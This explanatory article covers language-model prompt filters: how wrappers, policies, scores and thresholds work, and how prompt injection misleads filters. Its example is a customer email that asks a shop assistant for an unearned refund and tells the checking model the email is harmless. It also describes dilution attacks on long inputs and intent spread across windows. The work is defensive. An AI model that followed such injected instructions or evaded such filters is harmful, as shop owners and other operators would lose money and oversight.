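# Screening prompts with a second language model, and how injected instructions mislead it

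## What a filter model does and where the idea came from

A prompt filter is a language model that reads text on its way to another language model and decides whether to let it through. Companies put filters in front of chatbots, email assistants and other software built on large language models, mainly to stop requests for material the developer has forbidden and instructions that an outsider has slipped into a document or message. The model behind the filter, which does the application's main work, is called the target. The simplest filter is a general-purpose model with a short written instruction, roughly "here is some text, is it safe to pass on?", and a developer can set one up without training anything. But the filter has to read the suspect text to judge it, and that text can change what the filter does next.

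A shop's staff might use a support assistant that reads each customer email, looks up the order, drafts a reply and can issue small refunds. A customer writes about a late parcel, then adds an instruction telling the assistant to issue a refund the shop doesn't owe. Below that, the customer adds a sentence addressed to any model that checks the email before the assistant sees it, saying that the email is harmless.

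### One sequence of tokens

When the email arrives, the shop's software puts together a text for the target, called the assembled prompt. The developer's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, come first. They cover whom the assistant works for, how large a refund it may give, and what tone to take. The software then adds documents it has fetched, such as the returns policy, and the results of any tools it has run, here the order record. It also adds the email and the staff member's request for a draft reply. In 2022 developers assembled prompts by joining strings end to end, as the programmer Simon Willison noted with some surprise. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) gives the example of a translation service built from one line of instruction followed by the user's text.

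In today's interfaces, the developer supplies a list of messages, each with a role such as system, user or assistant. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library, explains that a template turns this list into a single run of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The template often adds control tokens to mark who is speaking and where a message ends. The guide compares two chat models fine-tuned from the same base model. They learned different conventions for these markers in training, and either would do much worse with the wrong ones.

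Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, describe the model's entire input, including system instructions, retrieved web pages and its own earlier reasoning, as one continuous stream. Role tags divide the stream and are supposed to determine how much authority each part has. System instructions outrank the user's, and the model should treat a tool's output as information, not as commands.

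In a parameterised SQL query, the program sends the command and the customer's data separately, so the database engine can never run the data as a command. A language model has no such division, as David C points out in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The model predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, whoever wrote them. In 2022 Willison had hoped for an interface with one slot for instructions and another for data, but by April 2023 he thought this extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

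### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is text that a model is given to process but treats as instructions. Willison coined the term on 12 September 2022, the day after Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3 was asked to translate a text and instead followed a command inside it. Prompt injection differs from a jailbreak, which is a prompt written to make a model produce what its developer has forbidden.

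People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, and Willison (2024) complained about this in a post on the difference. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his definitions, under which an attack counts as prompt injection only if the application combines trusted and untrusted text in its prompt. However, OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a security foundation's list of risks, classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. A product that advertises "prompt injection detection" may therefore be designed to detect either one.

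A jailbreak usually asks for something that a filter could recognise as forbidden, at least once it has seen through the disguise. An injected instruction, however, may be ordinary. "Refund this order" is a routine request from a member of staff but an attack in a customer's email, so the filter has to consider where an instruction came from as well as what it asks for.

Injections also differ in who plants them. The US standards institute NIST (2025) calls prompt injection direct when the attacker is the system's main user, and indirect when a third party plants instructions in a resource that the model will later read. Greshake and colleagues (2023) drew attention to the indirect kind in *Not what you've signed up for*, at a time when, they wrote, the working assumption was that the user prompts the model directly. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) describes an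 employer who asks a model to summarise a job candidate's strengths and weaknesses, where the candidate's CV contains an instruction to call that candidate the best fit. The injection comes from the untrusted CV, not the employer's trusted prompt, and it harms the employer. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses the term "prompt injection" only for the third-party case.

The shop's email is an indirect injection because the staff are the users and the customer is an outsider. If the customer had typed the same words into a chat window on the shop's website, the injection would have been direct. Willison also uses the example of an email assistant, where an incoming message gets the assistant to forward interesting mail to a stranger and then delete the traces, and nothing in the default design prevents this.

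### The filter in the pipeline

With a filter in place, the shop's software works through these steps before the target sees anything:

1. The email arrives, and the software selects the text under review, meaning whatever the filter is to judge. This could be the email alone or the whole assembled prompt.
2. The software puts a wrapper round that text. The wrapper is a fixed set of instructions and a question, and together with the text under review it makes up the filter's own prompt.
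3. The filter reads this prompt and produces a verdict, either a label (pass or block) or a score.
4. The software reads the verdict, comparing a score with a threshold. On a pass, it sends the assembled prompt to the target. On a block, it returns an error or a stock refusal.

NVIDIA's *LLM Self-Check*, the manual for one such tool, describes almost exactly this design. The software inserts the user's message into a yes/no question, and if the model answers "yes", it blocks the message, sends a canned apology and stops. Cloudera's *LLM judge in Guardrails* describes the scoring variant, in which a judge model scores each user message against a set of criteria and the software blocks any message below the pass mark.

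The filter and the main model are sometimes the same model. NVIDIA's tool lets a developer assign a separate model to the check, but it can fall back on the main one, which then does both jobs under different prompts. NIST warns that detection models of this kind may fail on the same inputs as the models they monitor, and that risk is probably highest when one model does both jobs.

In step 2, the customer's last sentence, which is addressed to the checking model, becomes part of the filter's prompt. That prompt is also an assembled prompt, with the developer's words and a stranger's words in one run of tokens. The payload, meaning the part of the text under review that an attacker wrote, therefore has two possible readers, and the attacker can write for both.

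A filter's miss rate is the share of hostile inputs it passes, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs it blocks. For the shop, a miss may mean paying a refund to a cheat, while a false alarm leaves an honest customer without an answer about a late parcel.

Developers often install other checks alongside the filter, and some look very similar to it. An output check reads what the target has produced and decides whether to release it. NVIDIA's tool has one, built the same way as the filter but with the target's response in place of the user's words. Unlike the filter, an output check runs after the target has read the email.

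A moderation classifier scores inputs or outputs without being asked a question. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe OpenAI's in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*. They trained it on labelled examples to predict whether a text falls into any of eight categories of sexual, hateful, violent, self-harm or harassing content. It has no wrapper, so it scores the customer's reassuring sentence like any other text. Such classifiers also make mistakes. An early version of OpenAI's rated a bare mention of black women as hateful with high confidence, apparently because of how such words appeared in its training data. Purpose-built safety models such as Llama Guard fall between the two types, since they are language models that developers have fine-tuned for classification.

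The crudest check is a list of banned phrases. David C warns against relying on one, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. A large part of a language model's appeal as a filter is that it can recognise paraphrases that no list contains.

### Where the idea came from

When Willison named prompt injection in a September 2022 post, he reported that people had already suggested using further AI prompts to detect it. He also passed on a counterexample from Marco Buono, who had written a text with one instruction for a translation model and another for the injection detector. The detector reported that no injection had taken place. Buono's detector was strictly an output check, since it read a log of the finished exchange, but the log included the user's text, so the instruction still reached the detector. The customer's email to the shop works the same way.

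Five days later, Willison (2022) set out his full objection in *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI*. He argued against classifying the input, classifying the output, and rewording the prompt so that the developer's instruction comes last. One of his two main arguments was about false alarms. Early web forums blocked malicious scripts by deleting anything that looked like an HTML tag, which left users unable to discuss HTML. A translation service with an injection filter would likewise refuse to translate an article about prompt injection, such as his own.

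His other argument was that nobody can be certain how well a filter model protects against injection. Correctly quoting user input stops SQL injection, and if a hole remains, the programmer knows how to close it. A language model is a black box, so nobody can say how complete a patch is if it relies on another language model. He argued that a filter that works 99% of the time is no good, because attackers will look for the other 1%. This argument concerns adaptive attacks, which people design or search for with knowledge of the particular defence. A miss rate measured on a fixed set of old attacks is weak evidence of how often a filter will miss adaptive ones.

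This argument is strongest where an attacker can keep trying without penalty and needs to succeed only once. It is weaker where failed attempts leave a record, and David C recommends logging because an attacker will probably need several tries to succeed. Willison allowed that 95% might be good enough for some applications, and that filtering might work where the input is a restricted subset of language. He wanted an enforced separation between instructions and untrusted text for anything with serious consequences. In an August 2024 update, he added that system prompts, which most providers offered by then, had not proved fully reliable at enforcing that separation.

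The version that most resembles today's filters appeared on 6 December 2022, within a week of ChatGPT's release, while users were posting ways round its restrictions. In *Using GPT-Eliezer against ChatGPT Jailbreaking*, Armstrong and Gorman (2022) proposed that a second, separate language model evaluate each prompt before ChatGPT sees it. If the evaluator answers yes, the prompt goes through; if it answers no, the user gets an error message. Rebecca Gorman, who co-founded the company Aligned AI with Stuart Armstrong, designed the scheme. It was meant to stop jailbreaks by users and did not consider third parties. For the trial, they used ChatGPT itself as the evaluator, with a wrapper that told it to act as a suspicious safety researcher.

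The evaluator did well on the handful of prompts Armstrong and Gorman tried. It rejected a poem about burglary, a guide to tax fraud in comic dialect and a drug recipe inside a story about the oracle at Delphi, and it let through a question about the time in a foreign city. In Aligned AI's post, they reported that the method "eliminates jailbreaking" in tests to date, but gave a 95% probability that somebody would break that exact version within a week. Their longer-term hope was that as models improved, they would understand the evaluator's instructions better and catch more. They gave a 70% probability that variants of the approach would be useful for the safety of AI short of superintelligence.

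Commenters soon found prompts that misled the evaluator. Others found that it rejected prompts it should have allowed. One, posting as Unnamed, submitted four requests, including ideas for a ten-year-old's birthday and a retelling of Beowulf to the tune of a sitcom theme, and the evaluator rejected all four. Four prompts are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, but these were clearly harmless.

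Another commenter, Platinuman, noted that OpenAI was apparently already doing something like this, since the ChatGPT web page sent a request to a moderation model. Gorman hadn't known, and asked whether that model had let so much through because it wasn't a prompted language model or because it was a badly prompted one. The system that Markov and colleagues had described four months earlier suggests the first explanation, and also that the model lacked the relevant categories. The system had none for burglary, tax fraud or drug recipes, or for attempts to override a model's instructions. A classifier can flag only what it was trained to flag, whereas a developer can add a rule to a prompted filter by typing it.

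Because of that flexibility, commercial products such as NVIDIA's and Cloudera's use the design, though generally as one layer among several. OpenAI lists automated systems that scan for and block injection attempts alongside model training, sandboxing and requests for the user's confirmation. David C advises buyers to beware of any product whose maker claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

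## How the wrapper prompt is built

A complete wrapper has six parts: a role for the filter, a warning about attackers, a policy, a slot for the text under review, a closing question and an answer format. Many wrappers leave some of these out. The one Armstrong and Gorman published in December 2022 has no policy, and its trial run suggests what goes wrong without one.

### From role to answer format

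Aligned AI's wrapper first gives the model the role of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, and describes him as having a strong security mindset. It then sets the task of analysing whether each prompt is safe to show to a superintelligent AI that works as a chatbot. A chat model normally carries out the requests it reads, and the role is meant to make this one assess them instead. Using a well-known persona also keeps the wrapper short, because the name implies a whole set of attitudes. Armstrong and Gorman considered spelling these out, with a detailed account of AI safety problems and a team of suspicious people examining each prompt.

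According to the warning, malicious hackers are crafting prompts to make the superintelligent AI do something dangerous, and some of the prompts the evaluator receives will come from them. This gives the evaluator a reason to distrust innocent wording. But the warning covers only attacks on the target, and nothing else in the wrapper prepares the evaluator for a prompt with instructions addressed to the evaluator itself, like the last sentence of the customer's email to the shop.

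The evaluator had no policy to apply, so it had to infer what "safe" meant. It rejected the burglary poem partly because the request would encourage the AI to think about breaking into houses, which might lead to worse behaviour later. That concern is reasonable for the superintelligence described in the wrapper, but odd for ChatGPT. The combination of a strong warning and no criteria may also explain why the evaluator rejected a request for ideas for a ten-year-old's birthday.

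NVIDIA's manual includes two sample wrappers. The short one contains almost no policy. It tells the model to check only whether the user's input would make a language model break moderation policies or depart from good, aligned responses, so the result depends on how the model interprets those phrases. The long one lists ten conditions, including abusive language, code, garbled text, requests for personal information and requests to forget the rules, any one of which is enough to block the input. The manual describes the long version as more robust but slower, though it gives no measurements. NVIDIA offers both only as starting points. The shop would certainly have to edit the list, because a customer who asks which address a parcel went to is asking for personal information.

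The 2022 wrapper does little to mark off the suspect prompt, which comes right after the question and is followed by a sentence saying that the prompt has ended. Armstrong and Gorman knew this was weak. They wrote in a footnote that the first precaution in any real implementation should be to make sure nobody can confuse the prompt with the rest of the text, and they later suggested putting a random sequence at each end of the prompt as a stopgap. NVIDIA's long wrapper puts the user's words in quotation marks. Its short wrapper only puts the label "Instruction" before them, which is a poor label for text that the filter must not obey.

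In their 2022 design, Armstrong and Gorman put their question both before and after the slot. The second placement is probably more useful, because the last words the model reads before answering are then the developer's rather than the user's. NVIDIA's wrappers also end with the question. However, "yes" means pass in the 2022 design and block in NVIDIA's, so a developer who borrows a question from one system has to check the code that reads the reply.

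The wrapper prompt specifies an answer format so that code can read the model's answer. In 2022, Armstrong and Gorman's format was yes or no, followed by a step-by-step explanation. Several readers pointed out that this order makes the model answer before it reasons, and Armstrong and Gorman agreed that reasoning first should work better.

### Where current designs put the policy

NVIDIA's wrappers are for general-purpose models. Purpose-built filter models are trained on a particular prompt format, and that training replaces much of what had to be written out in the 2022 wrapper. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a prompt with four parts: guidelines, the type of classification (a user's message or a model's reply), the conversation, and the output format. The prompt doesn't assign the model a persona or mention hackers. Meta has since revised the model several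 times, and two newer designs arrange the same material differently.

| Model | Where the policy sits | What marks the slot |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | In a category list, in the same user message as the text under review | Opening and closing tags in ordinary text |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | In the system message | The boundary between the system message and the user message |
| Shieldstral | In an instruction field and a question field, ahead of the text under review in the user message | A plain-text field label |

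Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives the template for Llama Guard 4. A single user message holds the task, the categories, the conversation and a request to assess only the last message in the conversation. The model answers "safe", or "unsafe" with the codes of the categories the message violates. The tags around each part are, in Meta's words, "not special tokens", so an attacker can type the same characters into an email.

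A developer can rewrite the default category list, and Inan and colleagues trained the original model to follow such changes. For some training examples, they deleted the category that the example violated and changed the correct answer to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers so that the model could not memorise them. None of the 14 default categories covers prompt injection, so the shop would have to write one that does. An unearned refund might count as fraud, which the list puts under non-violent crimes, but no category deals with instructions that come from the wrong person. Inan and colleagues reported some success with new policies and no further training, though their work was on harmful content.

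With gpt-oss-safeguard, the developer has to write the policy from the start. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models that interpret a policy supplied at the time of use. According to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, the policy goes in the system message and the text under review goes in the user message, so the policy has the role that models learn to rank highest. The guide recommends four sections: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't violate the policy, and four to six short examples near the borderline. It advises against words such as "generally" and "usually". A policy of about 10,000 tokens can still give reasonable results, but OpenAI's early testing suggested that 400 to 600 works best, and adding more policies to the same prompt slightly reduced accuracy. According to the guide, a traditional classifier trained on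 thousands of examples will probably do better on a given task.

A developer can easily lose the benefit of the separate roles. The guide's policy outline ends with a placeholder for the content, although the content belongs in the user message. In an example from Groq, a company that hosts the model, the system message holds a policy for detecting prompt injection that also ends with a placeholder for the content. Filling in either placeholder would put the customer's email in the system message, beside the rules for judging it.

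*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) divides the policy in two. A fixed system message explains the task, and the user message has three fields: an instruction, which sets the context and how strict to be; a query, which is one yes/no question; and a document, which is the text under review. The shop could ask whether a document tries to direct the assistant's behaviour for both customer and supplier emails, but set the strictness high for customers and lower for suppliers.

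Shieldstral depends heavily on training to make these fields work. Before this training, the underlying 3-billion-parameter model never flagged anything on a test of detailed policies. Calvi and colleagues trained it on about 54 million examples, many of which paired the same document with different questions. A message about setting fire to a house gets "yes" to a question about violence and "no" to a question about a related offence, so the model can't answer both correctly just by detecting that the text is bad. They also varied the wording of the instructions and the layout of the documents.

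On a new set of policies, Calvi and colleagues' Shieldstral reached an F1 score of 91.3%, a measure lowered by both misses and false alarms. The 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard reached 94.1%, but it is much slower because it writes out its reasoning first. The test had no prompt-injection category, although Shieldstral's training data did. The score therefore shows that Shieldstral can follow an unfamiliar policy on harmful content, but not how well it would answer the shop's question.

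### What to put in the slot

The developer also has to decide how much of the shop's assembled prompt the filter sees.

Amazon's cloud service Bedrock lets developers choose which parts of a prompt to check by putting tags around them. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains why, using a banking assistant as an example. The bank's system prompt sets the assistant's role and behaviour, and an attacker's message tries to give it a different role. The two have much the same form, so a filter that checked both could easily block the bank's own instructions. Tagging the user's message limits the check to that message. If a developer uses the service's basic interface, InvokeModel, without any tags, Bedrock doesn't look for prompt attacks at all, although its other content filters check the whole prompt.

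The tags also save money because the filter processes less text. AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* suggests not tagging the system prompt, search results from trusted sources, or earlier turns of a conversation that the filter may already have checked. It also recommends a new random tag name for every request.

Both guides treat what the user typed as the suspect text. In the shop, the user is a member of staff, so a developer who followed the examples literally would have the filter check the request for a draft reply and skip the email. The filter needs to check any text that outsiders can write, whichever part of the prompt it arrives in. That includes the email, and may include the order record if customers can type delivery notes at the checkout.

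Suppose the developer shows the filter each of these pieces separately. The email asks the assistant to follow the note on the order, and the note asks for a full refund. Neither request is unusual, and the filter cannot detect that together they let the customer direct the refund. Even a single email can be hard to judge alone, because honest customers also ask for refunds and the facts that would show this one to be unearned are in the order record. The same problem affects AWS's suggestion about earlier turns, since two messages can each pass a filter that would have blocked them together.

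Giving the filter the whole assembled prompt restores these connections but also causes the bank's problem. The shop's system prompt consists of instructions to a model, so a filter that checks for attempts to instruct a model will find several.

The harmless parts of a prompt can also push a verdict the other way. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three versions of Llama Guard and two general OpenAI models as filters. Each filter judged 6,795 harmful requests alone and then with five retrieved Wikipedia passages. The passages changed the verdict in 10.9% of cases on average, and 72% of the changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 changed its verdict most often, in 24% of cases. Adding a single passage was enough to change a substantial number of verdicts.

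The passages also changed verdicts on harmless requests, but most of those changes were corrections, and false alarms fell. Encyclopaedic text seems to push these filters towards "safe" whatever the request. She and her colleagues then rewrote the wrapper to tell the filter that the input might contain retrieved documents and that it should ignore them. Three of the five filters changed their verdicts less often, but in four of the five, a larger share of the remaining changes were for the worse.

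These were requests for harmful content, so the percentages may not carry over to injected instructions. Still, a developer who shows the filter everything should expect the system prompt to cause false alarms and the padding to cause misses, and has no reason to think these errors will cancel out.

Llama Guard's format is a compromise, since the model reads the earlier conversation but judges only the last message.

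The shop's developer would probably do best to write a few lines of background into the wrapper and put only the outsiders' text in the slot. The background would explain that the text comes from a customer, and that customers may ask for refunds but may not give the assistant orders. The email and the delivery note would go in the slot together so that the filter could connect them. The filter still couldn't tell whether a refund was due, but the software that issues refunds can check that against the order record.

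### Long inputs and windowed scanning

Some text is too long for the filter to process at once. Inan and colleagues trained the first Llama Guard on sequences of 4,096 tokens, and She and colleagues had to drop Llama Guard 2 from their tests with eight or more passages because most of the prompts no longer fitted. The developer can either cut the text off at the limit, which leaves the rest unchecked, or use windowed scanning. In windowed scanning, the software splits the text into sections called windows, runs the filter on each and usually blocks the whole text if the filter flags any window. The windows may overlap so that a sentence on a boundary appears whole in at least one.

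Splitting can help even when the text would fit. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed short harmful passages in Wikipedia text of increasing length and tested 15 filters, counting different strictness settings of the same model separately. As the text grew from about 250 to 32,000 words, the share of harmful passages caught fell by 50 percentage points on average. Llama Guard 4 fell from 56% to 7%. gpt-oss-safeguard had the smallest drop, from 84% to 69%.

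To test whether length itself was the cause, Chen et al. filled the same space with copies of the harmful passage. Detection then fell only from 85% to 68%, compared with 76% to 25% with Wikipedia text. Most of the loss therefore came from dilution, as the harmful passage became a smaller share of the filter's input. She et al., by contrast, found that extra passages did little further damage after the first. Their prompts were far shorter, and they used a standard template to combine the documents with the request, whereas Chen et al. inserted the harmful passage into running text. Either difference might explain the disagreement.

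Splitting a document into windows counters the dilution, because a harmful passage takes up much more of a 200-word window than of a 30,000-word document. Chen and colleagues tried windows of 64 to 512 words and chose the best size for each filter and text length. The average F1 score of six filters rose from 65% to 82%, although filters that already performed well on long text gained little. The method takes more compute, since the filter has to process the wrapper again with every window.

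Checking a text in windows also gives the filter more chances to raise a false alarm. If the filter wrongly blocks a harmless window with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it will block a harmless text of *n* windows with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per window, it would block about 18% of harmless texts that are 20 windows long. The real figure would probably be lower, because errors within one document are unlikely to be fully independent. Still, a threshold that suits short emails may be too strict for long contracts.

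Filters that scan a long prompt in windows and judge each window separately can miss intent spread across the prompt, as Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Prompt Overflow*. In Chen and colleagues' procedure, the filter reads the whole text first and scans windows only if the text passes. This gives the filter two chances to catch a harmful passage in one place, but thinly spread intent may escape both readings. The first may miss it because the rest of the text dilutes it, and the second because no window contains enough of it.

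## How the filter reaches a verdict, and what its errors cost

The wrapper ends with a request for an answer, and the shop's software has to turn the filter's answer into a pass or a block. The software can read the first word, compute a score from the probabilities of "yes" and "no", read a confidence number written by the filter, or take the verdict from a structured record. Each method sometimes fails on ordinary email, even when no attacker is involved.

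### Reading the answer

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the software then picks one. If the wrapper asks whether to block the email, the first token, "yes" or "no", can serve as the verdict. A commenter on Aligned AI's 2022 post noted that the filter could stop there, since nothing after the first word affected the decision. Stopping early saves time and money.

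The verdict isn't always in the first token, though. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested a safety model that starts its replies with two line breaks. They compared the probabilities of the two labels at the first position, where both had almost no probability, and measured a block rate of zero for a model that blocks almost everything. They now check the labels' combined probability and treat anything well short of 100% as a format failure.

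Some software searches the whole reply for keywords instead. NVIDIA's manual page *nemoguardrails.llm.output_parsers* describes a function that treats "safe" or "no" as a pass and "unsafe" or "yes" as a block. This works if the model answers in one word, but taken literally, the rules would also pass an email the model called "not safe".

A score keeps more information than a word. If "yes" means block, the usual score is

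P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

and the software blocks any email that scores above a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 gives the same verdict as picking the likelier word. Lowering it catches more attacks and blocks more honest customers, so the developer can make the filter stricter without rewriting the wrapper.

The division can hide a format failure. If "yes" has a probability of 3% and "no" has 1%, the score is 0.75, which looks confident even though the model gave 96% to other tokens. Some of that 96% may belong to other spellings, so *Granite Guardian* (2024) adds up variants such as "Yes" and "yes" before dividing. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), which describes an image filter, adds a small constant to each label's share, which pulls the score towards 0.5 when neither label is likely.

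With some models the score is almost always close to 0 or 1, so moving the threshold does very little. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) reports tests of language models as verifiers, a related yes/no task. For one of them, Gemma, the less likely answer was missing from the 100 most likely tokens for 84–99% of scores. In a sample of these cases, that answer's median probability was about one in ten billion. Taking the logarithm of P(yes)/P(no) separates scores that would otherwise all round to 1, but it didn't give a usable range for Gemma, and the researchers went back to picking the more likely word.

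*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that guard models tend to be overconfident, so a score of 0.9 does not mean there is a 90% chance that the email is an attack. A developer therefore has to set the threshold by trial. *FlexGuard* (2026) suggests either using cut-offs of 20, 40 and 60 on a 100-point risk scale for strict, moderate and loose enforcement, or trying every cut-off on a small set of labelled examples and keeping the best. The shop could label some of its own old emails and use those as the examples.

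Many commercial models don't expose their token probabilities. A developer using one can instead ask it to write a confidence number. One of the 2022 commenters tried asking for a percentage, and the same prompt got 90% "no", then 100% "yes", then 100% "no" with an explanation that plainly meant "yes".

In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) compared written confidence with token probabilities on nine sets of safety data. They set each threshold so that the filter blocked at most 1% of harmless texts. Using token probabilities, the model QwQ-32B caught 30.6% of unsafe texts on average. Using its written confidence, it caught 10.0%, and on five of the nine sets it caught none. The researchers attribute this to models' tendency to write the same few round numbers, so harmless and unsafe texts get the same score and no threshold can separate them.

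The same thing may have happened in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection* describes a ready-made filter that returns a record with a "flagged" field and a written confidence, with a threshold of 0.7 in the example. Its default model, gpt-4.1-mini, scored a random attack above a random harmless conversation about 93% of the time, but it caught no attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. The larger gpt-4.1 caught all of them but took about twice as long, roughly three seconds.

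Code can read a structured record more easily than free text, if the model follows the format. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare pairs of answers and give a verdict in free text, and the code could not parse about 24% of the replies. Ayyagari then made the service enforce a fixed format. Failures can be very rare with this approach. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), a grading model returned valid records in at least 99.99% of 486,620 calls.

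A valid record can still be ambiguous. If it contains "flagged: false" and "confidence: 0.95", the model is probably sure that the email is harmless, but code that only checks the confidence against a threshold will block it. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, Le, Goh and Tang (2026) avoid this by combining the two fields into one score. "Safe" with high confidence becomes 0, "safe" with low confidence 0.4, "attack" with low confidence 0.6, and "attack" with high confidence 1.

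A filter may give the same email a different verdict on a second run, whatever the format. Ayyagari ran four models ten times on identical inputs, with the randomness setting at zero. Between 0.13% and about 10% of verdicts changed between runs, depending on the model. These models were ranking answers, not screening prompts, but Le and colleagues saw some variation in their filters too.

### When there is no usable answer

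Sometimes the filter times out or returns something the code can't interpret. A model that reasons before answering can also use up its whole token allowance on reasoning and return an empty verdict. NVIDIA's *Content Safety* describes this failure for gpt-oss-safeguard, among others. NVIDIA's self-check tool treats an empty verdict as unsafe and blocks the message.

*PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a filter that stops programmers from sending confidential data to a coding assistant. The filter blocks the prompt whenever the check fails, whether the cause is a ten-second timeout, a network error, an invalid record or an unknown label. The reason given is that a leak is irreversible, while a false alarm only inconveniences the programmer.

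According to OpenAI's *Quickstart*, if a check fails to run, by default the company's library continues as though the check had found nothing. OpenAI calls this "Fail-Safe Mode", a name that a hurried developer could easily misread. A stricter setting raises an error instead.

Blocking is the better default for the shop because the assistant can spend money and a strange email is more likely than a normal one to produce a strange reply from the filter. But blocking on failure is tolerable only if failures are rare. At Ayyagari's 24% failure rate, the shop would turn away almost a quarter of its customers. A sensible rule would be to retry once, then pass the email to staff to answer without the assistant. The software should also count these cases separately, or a formatting bug will look like a wave of attacks.

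### Reasoning before or after the verdict

Aligned AI's wrapper asked the model for its verdict first and its explanation second, so after writing "no", the model went on to explain that answer. The explanation may have had little to do with what produced the verdict. One reader compared the wrapper to telling someone to answer without thinking and then invent a justification.

Some of the explanations from the 2022 trial do read that way. The evaluator rejected a request to imitate a computer terminal and listed three red flags. One was the user's plan to put English remarks in curly brackets, supposedly a common way for hackers to evade detection. The evaluator's stated reason for rejecting the burglary poem deserves the same caution.

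Asking for the reasoning before the verdict at least lets the reasoning affect the verdict. Another commenter's wrapper was already doing this in 2022, with a record that put the "reasoning" field before the "verdict" field. It also allowed a third verdict, "flag", to send difficult cases to a person, but the model overused it.

A filter that reasons before giving its verdict can be more accurate overall but catch fewer unsafe texts when false alarms must be rare. Chegini and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as a safety classifier and ran it with and without reasoning. Reasoning improved overall accuracy, but when they limited false alarms to 1%, the model caught only 13.8% of unsafe texts with reasoning, compared with 40.0% without it.

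To find out why, they interrupted the reasoning after each token and asked for a verdict. For one harmless text, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99%. Reasoning tended to make the model nearly certain, even when it was wrong, and a threshold can't remove a false alarm that scores as high as a real attack. Telling the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was, say, 90% certain helped, but the version without reasoning still did better at the 1% limit.

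A developer who uses only the filter's label and can tolerate some false alarms will probably get better results by having the filter reason before it answers. When the false-alarm rate must be very low, a score taken without reasoning may be better. These findings come from tests on harmful content, and the results could differ for injected instructions.

### A million prompts a day

Such low false-alarm rates matter because attacks are usually rare. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 prompts a day and 1 in 10,000 is hostile. Its filter misses 10% of the hostile prompts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones, which would be a good result on most of the tests described here.

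| | Blocked | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hostile prompts | 90 | 10 |
| 999,900 harmless prompts | about 5,000 | about 994,900 |

The filter blocks about 5,090 prompts, of which about 90, or 1.8%, are attacks. Catching the ten attacks it misses would raise this share only to 2%. For half of the blocked prompts to be attacks, the filter would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.009%, or one harmless prompt in 11,000.

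The filter stops 90 attacks but wrongly blocks 5,000 prompts, so it is still worth using if a successful attack does more than about 56 times as much harm as a wrongly blocked prompt. A large fraudulent refund might do that much more harm than a delayed reply about a parcel, but a rude poem probably wouldn't. This threshold assumes that every attack would have worked on the target. If the target would have resisted half of them, the threshold doubles to about 111.

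Having people review all 5,090 daily blocks would be expensive, since at one minute each the reviews would take 85 hours. A slower second model could check only the flagged prompts, roughly as the two-stage classifier in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code does. If the second check cleared 90% of the false alarms and none of the attacks, about 15% of the remaining blocks would be correct.

### Which harmless prompts get blocked

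False alarms don't affect all users equally. In 2022, the tester whose four harmless prompts were all rejected got the birthday question through by asking for "safe" ideas, although the word hardly changed the request. Another reader blamed the rejections on the wrapper's warning about hackers. Adding a reminder that many users are honest made the evaluator's objections more specific but didn't stop them.

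Commercial products have also struggled with certain kinds of request. *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compares the filters on three unnamed cloud platforms. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, set all the filters to their strictest setting and tested them with 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreaks that had already worked on some model. It finished the tests before 10 March 2025.

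| Platform | Harmless prompts blocked | Of these, code reviews | Jailbreaks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (0.1%) | 1 | 65 (53%) |
| 2 | 6 (0.6%) | 6 | 112 (91%) |
| 3 | 131 (13.1%) | 25 | 114 (92%) |

All seven false alarms on Platforms 1 and 2 were requests to review ordinary code. Platform 3 blocked 25 code review requests and 95 mathematics questions. It caught two more jailbreaks than Platform 2 but blocked 125 more harmless prompts, too many to be worthwhile for almost any business.

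The overall false-alarm rate depends on who sends the prompts. A filter that blocks 0.6% of a mixed set might block far more of a software company's prompts and almost none of a florist's. Some false alarms come from the policy rather than the model. NVIDIA's longer sample wrapper lists code as a reason to block, so a filter that followed it perfectly would reject every code review request.

Filters also tend to wrongly flag harmless prompts on sensitive subjects. Zhang and colleagues ran two safety models, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, on 100 harmless prompts that matched the topics of 100 harmful ones. The models' false-alarm rates differed by 22 percentage points.

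### Singapore's test of model judges

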